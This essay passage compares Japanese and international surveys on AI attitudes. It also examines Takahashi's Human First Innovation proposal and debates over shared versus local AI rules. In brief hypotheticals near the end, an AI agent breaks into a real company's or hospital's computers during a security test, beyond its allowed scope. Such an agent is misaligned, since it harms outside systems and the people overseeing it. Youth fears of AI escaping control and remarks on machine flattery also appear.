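In February 2026 the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, surveyed 1,000 people aged 17 to 19 online in each of six countries. The results give more detail on what teenagers expect from AI. They appear in *第78回18歳意識調査* (2026), the 78th of the foundation's surveys of 18-year-olds' opinions.

| Share of respondents (per cent) | Japan | US | UK | China | South Korea | India |
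|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does society more good than harm | 64.5 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 74.1 | 70.2 | 76.6 |
| Generative AI will solve labour shortages | 68.2 | 51.5 | 56.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| Often use it to air worries or complaints | 21.8 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 20.0 | 26.4 | 15.3 |
| Have never used generative AI | 18.3 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Young Japanese people expect more good from AI than young Americans and Britons, as Takahashi would predict, but less than young people in China, South Korea and India. If comics explain why expectations are higher in Japan than in the United States, something else must explain why they are higher still in India, unless the same comics had a comparable influence there, which would need evidence.

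Japan's lead over the two Western countries is also uneven. It is widest on labour shortages, at 17 points over the United States and 12 over Britain. The British were more hopeful than the Japanese about several other benefits, such as AI leading more people to start businesses or making access to information fairer. Japanese respondents named the low birth rate and the ageing population as their country's most important problems. These results fit Takahashi's point about the ageing society better than the idea of a general warmth learned from cartoons. Her point is still an incomplete explanation, because Indian respondents were more hopeful than the Japanese although few of them mentioned either problem.

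Japanese respondents were a little less worried about the risks of AI than most. They agreed less than respondents anywhere except China with eight of the survey's ten warnings about AI. But worry was still high in every country. In Japan, 77.0 per cent thought that AI could make mistakes without humans noticing, and 74.5 per cent thought that it would weaken people's ability to think.

The risk figures may also understate Japanese fear of AI. Japanese respondents were less inclined to agree with statements on many subjects, including their own abilities and role in society, and far more likely to give a noncommittal answer. When asked how AI would change schools, 20.1 per cent said they did not know, compared with at most 6.2 per cent elsewhere. This tendency may account for part of the low nervousness that Ipsos found. It cannot explain why Japanese respondents expected more good from AI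 than the Americans and British did, because it would have lowered that figure too.

The survey also casts doubt on how typical Takahashi's students were. About 70 per cent of the young people in her project were excited about Japan in 2030. In the Nippon Foundation's survey, only 15.6 per cent of Japanese respondents expected their country to get better, the lowest share among the six countries. The questions were different and were asked several years apart, but the gap is very large.

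### Fears within Japan

Takahashi listed unemployment and an "AI divide" among the fears of Europeans, but Japanese people also feared such a divide when she was writing. Inaba (2020), in *AI はどのように社会をかえるか* ("How Will AI Change Society?"), reports a 2018 survey in which 79.2 per cent of Japanese respondents expected AI to widen economic gaps and 67.9 per cent expected it to weaken human relationships. Respondents were evenly divided on jobs, and only 34.2 per cent thought AI would make them happier. These fears are now found outside Europe more generally. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries.

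People may report little worry about a harm because they think it will not happen, or because they expect it and do not mind. The researcher Tetsushi Tanibe separated these two reasons in an online survey of 1,000 Japanese adults in December 2024, published as *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (2026) ("A Survey of Risk Perception Concerning the Development and Use of AI"). Respondents considered nine things that might happen to the data behind AI, such as a leak after a cyberattack, and rated each from 1 to 5 for how likely it was and then for how bad it would be for society.

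Tanibe's respondents thought all nine events about equally likely, with averages between 3.61 and 3.86, but their ratings of how bad each event would be varied much more. They thought the most likely event was that developers would train AI on whatever people type into it, yet they rated this the least bad, at 3.20, compared with 3.97 for a leak after an attack. So at least some of the calm about AI in Japan is tolerance of things people expect to happen. If *Doraemon* had taught these respondents that machines are harmless, they should have thought trouble unlikely, and they did not. However, the nine events concern only the handling of data.

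Of Tanibe's respondents, 46.0 per cent saw more good than bad in AI and 16.2 per cent saw more bad. Respondents rated AI above nuclear power, genetically modified crops and cultured meat, and below space exploration. But 65.8 per cent expected AI to bring unforeseen risks, which worried them more than unemployment or any other specific harm. Tanibe warns that people who join a web panel are probably more at ease with information technology than the rest of the population, so the true balance may be less favourable.

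Even people who already use generative AI have both hopes and worries about it. Japan's Consumer Commission, a government advisory body, surveyed 1,442 users in February 2026. More than half trusted it, but almost 60 per cent were uneasy about false information, threats to privacy and losing their ability to think.

### Using AI

The picture of an AI-loving Japan is weakest on actual use. As the table shows, young Japanese people were the most likely of the six nationalities never to have tried generative AI. The best evidence on adults is the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *都民の AI に関する意識調査* (2026) ("Survey of Tokyo Residents' Attitudes to AI"), which surveyed 10,082 residents aged 15 and over between November 2025 and January 2026. About 47 per cent had ever used AI in their private lives, and 31 per cent had not and did not intend to. In 20 of the 21 countries that Ipsos (2026) surveyed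 for Google, more than half of respondents had used an AI application in the previous year, but the two surveys used different methods, so the comparison is rough.

Fear does not seem to keep most people from using AI. When the Tokyo government asked non-users why they did not use it, the most common answers were that they had no particular reason, did not know how and did not need it. Doubts about accuracy came fourth, at 21.6 per cent, and worries about security fifth.

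Some Japanese AI users treat it as a confidant, the closest parallel in these surveys to Nobita's relationship with Doraemon. More than a fifth of the Japanese teenagers often used it to air their worries or complaints, a higher share than in the United States or Britain. South Koreans were even more likely to do so, so this habit is not distinctively Japanese either. Japan was, however, the only country where generative AI made the list of most trusted sources of information, with 11.9 per cent.

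### Whether anyone has measured the comics

None of these results shows how comics affected people's attitudes. Tanibe and the Nippon Foundation did not ask what people had read or watched as children, and the robot studies in Kureha's summary compared people by nationality, not by whether they had read comics. Takahashi's own results, as she reports them, do not link the young people's answers to *Astro Boy* or *Doraemon*.

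Tanibe's survey suggests that Japanese people do not picture AI as much like either character. Respondents tended to imagine something that follows rules and makes few mistakes, and they doubted that it could improvise or cope with the unexpected. Of the kinds of AI that the survey asked about, they were least enthusiastic about researchers developing one that judges right and wrong for itself, as Astro does in every story. Tanibe notes that the survey cannot show where these images came from.

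The Tokyo government asked residents what AI is in comparison with human beings. Half chose a tool that supports human work, and only 7.5 per cent chose an autonomous thing that humans cannot control. Most residents evidently do not picture AI as the Terminator. But the list of answers did not include a friend or companion, so the survey could not show how many think of AI as something like Doraemon.

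In the same survey, 60.9 per cent of people aged 70 or over called AI a tool, against 40.9 per cent of teenagers, and the older group was more than twice as likely to expect AI to spread false information. Many of those in their seventies were children when Astro reached television in 1963, and their answers do not suggest that he made his first audience especially warm towards intelligent machines. This is only a rough check and does not refute Takahashi, because older people differ from teenagers in many ways besides their childhood television.

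A fair comparison of readers with non-readers would have to match them by age and education, and account for the likelihood that children who already like machines choose stories about robots. The greatest difficulty would be finding anyone who grew up in Japan without Doraemon.

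## What Takahashi concludes for AI ethics and the perception of risk

Takahashi and her Cambridge colleagues already treat cultural differences as a problem for AI ethics, although nobody has yet measured how the comics have affected Japanese attitudes. On 12 September 2018 she chaired a one-day workshop on the subject at Waseda for up to 40 invited guests. According to the programme, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global AI Narratives* (2018), AI will affect the whole world, so people from different cultures will have to manage it together. The programme adds that their religions, books and films have led them to picture intelligent machines differently, and that they need to understand how others see these machines before they can trust one another.

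### The Tokyo workshop

Many of the guests could use what they heard, including officials from the communications and economy ministries, a member of the British embassy, an engineer from Honda, an editorial writer from the *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Three Cambridge researchers, including the centre's director, Stephen Cave, spoke about British AI narratives. Takahashi and three other speakers covered Japan. A session on Korea followed, with a law professor who directs Open Net Korea and three researchers from universities of science and technology.

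The day ended with a long group exercise on "Cultural Differences between East and West about AI Images". The title grouped Japan and Korea together, although the programme had earlier given them separate sessions. This grouping is doubtful, since in Nomura's comparison of students, the South Koreans and the Americans were the ones who resembled each other. Participants were also likely to find differences between East and West because they spent the afternoon looking for them.

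The premise about trust is reasonable but incomplete. A British official might fully understand why a Japanese colleague is fond of Astro Boy and still want to see the results of a company's safety tests.

### Human First Innovation

Takahashi's proposal for AI ethics is Human First Innovation, the idea that people should work across disciplines and cultures to develop AI for human dignity and happiness. She was using the name by December 2017, when *Appearances*, her list of talks, records a keynote at the communications ministry with the subtitle "Is Human First Innovation Wishful Thinking?" She asked the same question in the title of her 2019 article.

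In her March 2019 slides, Takahashi divided the proposal into three parts. "Human first" means starting from people's needs instead of the technology, and moving "From Nation First to Human First". "Cross-disciplinary innovation" brings engineers together with scholars of society and culture, and her examples include Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. "Smart wisdom" is what people gain when they work out their place in a society with AI and use the technology to remake themselves. She illustrated smart wisdom with a drawing of Astro Boy, so she uses the character to represent an ethical ideal as well as Japanese attitudes to robots, which he represents elsewhere in her work.

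By 2025 the third part had become "self-creation", which Takahashi defined for Waseda Weekly as the ability to keep reinventing oneself and society through experience. This was mostly a change of name, since self-creation was already in her 2019 slides. There she derived it from sociologists' theories of identity and presented it alongside the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning about "the rise of the useless class", people who have no work in an automated economy.

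In the interview, Takahashi gives the example of a taxi driver facing a future of driverless cars. She suggests that instead of despairing, the driver should ask what he or she really wants to do, and could use generative AI to become a film director or picture book author tomorrow. This is encouraging advice for a student, but less helpful for a 55-year-old driver with a mortgage. Generative AI would also make picture books easier for everyone else to produce, which would probably make it harder to earn a living from them.

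The proposal is also her way of moving beyond the division between Japan and the West. She told Waseda Weekly that AI should be a technology for all of humanity, not for the benefit of one country. She has long held this aim, and gave talks on "de-Westernising" media studies in 2006 and 2007. Starting from human needs also avoids the techno-orientalist habit of treating Western fears as normal and Japanese attitudes as a curiosity. But the proposal is hard to reconcile with slides that label the West negative and Japan positive.

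Dignity and happiness can conflict. A lonely woman in a nursing home may be happier if she believes that a robot loves her, but respect for her dignity may require telling her that it doesn't. Human First Innovation includes both values without ranking them.

### What young people told the United Nations

Takahashi has applied the proposal in two projects with young people. One is GenZAI, part of Moonshot, a Japanese research and development programme that looks ahead to 2050. GenZAI aims to involve today's young people in planning a future with AI. She has used it in talks on digital governance, on trust in smart cities and, at a robotics conference in December 2022, on how to make robots "friendly".

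Takahashi also led a United Nations project with Lambert Hogenhout, the organisation's chief of data and emerging technologies. *A Future with AI* (Hogenhout and Takahashi, 2022) reports on the project's survey of 254 people aged 10 to 24 in 36 countries. Participants also submitted 47 essays on good AI, bad AI or the future of work, and 79 participants helped refine a joint statement. The method follows from the proposal because the researchers asked the people who will live with the technology what they want from it.

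Most respondents (93.2 per cent) saw AI as positive and 68 per cent trusted it, although 76 per cent did not understand how it works. About three-quarters thought the risks serious but controllable. Respondents worried most about unemployment (75 per cent) and military uses (74.3 per cent), followed by malfunctions, invasion of privacy and dependence on AI. Asked what AI should never be allowed to do, 89.6 per cent chose killing people, and 55 per cent chose creating even more powerful AI.

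Many of the young people in Takahashi's Japanese survey were wary of machines in care work. In one question, 62.5 per cent wanted no AI in the care of elderly people and 78.3 per cent wanted none in childcare. The wording mattered, because only 40 per cent ruled out AI caring for the elderly when asked about absolute limits. Most respondents did not want robots to have a heart or a personality, which would exclude robots like Astro and Doraemon.

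Hogenhout and Takahashi acknowledge that the participants were early adopters, with internet access and probably an interest in technology. There were also only seven participants per country on average, too few to represent their countries. The survey is better evidence that people can be enthusiastic about AI and still want strict limits on it than it is of what young people worldwide believe. In November 2022 the project held workshops for young people and companies including Google, Nvidia and Honda. The workshops produced recommendations for industry and governments, according to the United Nations' *A Future with AI* (2022).

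### The risks she names

In the 2025 interview, Takahashi named three risks of AI. The first is dependence, when people hand over too many of their worries and decisions to it. The second is a decline in autonomy, as people used to instant answers have fewer occasions to think for themselves. The third is bias, which a system picks up from its training data and repeats in its answers. She did not want people to avoid AI because of these risks. She had heard of people with depression who gained confidence by practising conversation with a chatbot and were able to return to their daily lives.

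Dependence and lost autonomy are dangers of a machine that people like and that works well, since people would not confide in a hostile one like the Terminator. In the comic, Nobita runs to Doraemon for a gadget whenever he is in trouble, so readers who grew up with the series have a familiar example of dependence, though they may not fear it. Takahashi does not make this connection, but her list of dangers is close to what one would expect from someone who thinks of AI as a companion.

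Takahashi did not mention loss of control or human extinction in the interview, but this is little evidence of her opinion on either, because the interviewer had asked about communication between AI and humans. She had written about risk more generally in a column for the communications ministry's 2019 White Paper. She filed her announcement of the column under "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities), but the announcement contains no argument about AGI.

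In the UN report, the concern about loss of control comes from the participants, whose essays included the theme of AI getting out of control and dominating humans. A 16-year-old from Lebanon wrote that AI becomes more dangerous the more responsibility people give it, and listed nuclear weapons, electricity grids and autopilots. The participants' joint statement says that the risks are serious and "can be controlled". Hogenhout and Takahashi present these views as evidence of what young people believe, which does not show that the beliefs are correct.

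### From stories to safeguards

Takahashi's work with Cambridge implies that stories can affect how technology is regulated, though she does not set out the argument herself. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can imagine it, and stories make some dangers easier to imagine than others. Voters then ask for protection from the dangers they have in mind, and governments respond. The CCRC, a research centre at Keio University, held its own workshop with the Cambridge researchers the day before Takahashi's. It states directly that how people talk about future technologies can significantly influence their regulation.

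If so, people who think of the Terminator will want a way to switch machines off and a ban on autonomous weapons, while people who think of Doraemon may care more about whether a companion keeps secrets or makes its owner helpless. Both sets of demands are sensible, and a country that adopted only one would be exposed to the dangers the other addresses.

Some evidence supports the first step. In the White Paper that carried Takahashi's column, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2019) describes an online survey that the Nomura Research Institute conducted in 2016 with almost 1,400 people in each of Japan, the United States and Germany. The institute showed respondents a humanoid robot, a robot vacuum cleaner, a shop guide and a factory robot, and asked how well each matched their image of a robot. Japanese respondents were more likely than the others to picture a humanoid,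 and the ministry relays a suggestion that *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon* may be the reason.

The next step in the argument looks weaker. In the same survey, 60 to 70 per cent of people in all three countries said they could accept robots in their lives, so the comics may have influenced what Japanese people pictured without making them more willing to live with robots. The UN results point the same way, since almost all respondents liked AI and almost all wanted to forbid it to kill. However, a proper test would require asking people both which machines came to mind and which safeguards they would choose, and neither survey included both questions.

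Even if stories influence what people demand, they are not a guide to how large a danger is. Kasahara's closing remarks at the Tokyo workshop show how a friendly image can mislead. He said that every robot hero in Japan obeys laws like the novelist Isaac Asimov's fictional rules against harming humans, and that all of Waseda's robots "have been safe for humans and obeyed the law of robotics". His examples include robots that play the keyboard, the flute and the clarinet. A robot that plays the flute is safe mainly because it can do little else, so its record does not show that a more capable machine would be safe.

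People may also trust AI because they know little about it. The ministry cites a complaint that Japanese news reports often describe a service as using AI without explaining which part uses it or what its limits are.

A hostile image can cause the opposite mistake. The ministry's example is Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which limited cars to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required somebody to walk in front with a red flag. The ministry says the law delayed the spread of the car in Britain, and uses it to explain why public acceptance matters for AI. Because the ministry wants AI adopted, it has an obvious reason to prefer this example to one in which people were too trusting.

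Some dangers resemble neither character. For example, an AI agent might break into a real company's computers during a security test because it mistook them for part of the exercise. People need tests and incident records, not culture, to estimate how often such things will happen, though culture has a proper role in deciding how much risk is worth accepting for a given benefit.

### One set of rules or several

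In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues are more optimistic about agreement between East Asia and the West than people who stress deep cultural differences. They argue that misunderstanding, relative to fundamental disagreement, undermines trust more than people often suppose. They add that people can sometimes agree on a practical rule while disagreeing about the values behind it. For example, a Christian and a Shinto priest could agree to forbid a care robot from filming people in the bath without agreeing on whether it has a spirit.

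This partly supports Takahashi, because a workshop like hers could reduce misunderstanding. It gives less support to her contrast between a fearful West and a hopeful Japan, which could itself create misunderstanding if officials took it as a description of their foreign colleagues. More than 90 per cent of the UN project's respondents also wanted international collaboration on AI, and their statement calls for international rules on how engineers design it and how companies and governments use it.

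Bland (2024) makes the case for local rules in *Ecological Empathy in the East and West*, a report on two workshops in Tokyo about AI that imitates empathy. Each workshop brought together about 16 people from universities, industry, law and consumer groups. They agreed that current standards are mostly Western and adapt poorly to other regions. Their reasons included the practical problems that standards committees tend to meet during Western working hours and that a Japanese member who waits politely to speak may never get the chance.

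Other reasons concerned what users want. The participants thought that flattery from a machine might be more acceptable in East Asia, where people may expect it as politeness, and that treating a machine as alive was more normal in Japan. They proposed a strict minimum standard for everybody, with national additions. Developers would also have to explain how their designs allow for cultural differences among customers.

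Bland's team began the workshops assuming that Japan accepts technology more readily than the West, though it called this a possible "massive oversimplification". The participants' agreement that there are cultural differences is therefore not strong independent evidence that these differences exist. The participants also agreed that East Asian countries differ from one another and that there are differences within Japan, so a national addition could misrepresent many of the people it was supposed to suit.

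The proposal is hardest to apply to inspection. According to Bland, people in East Asia may prefer to trust a developer to obey the law, without the shame of having an overseer. A country that dropped outside inspection for that reason would be removing part of the common standard rather than adding to it. Public trust in a company does not show that the company deserves it, and Bland's participants themselves thought Japanese trust might need to be reconsidered as Western technology spreads in Japan.

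A minimum standard is most needed where harm crosses borders. An AI agent running in California can break into a hospital's computers in Osaka, so both countries need a rule against it, but their rules on how affectionately a robot may speak to patients can differ.
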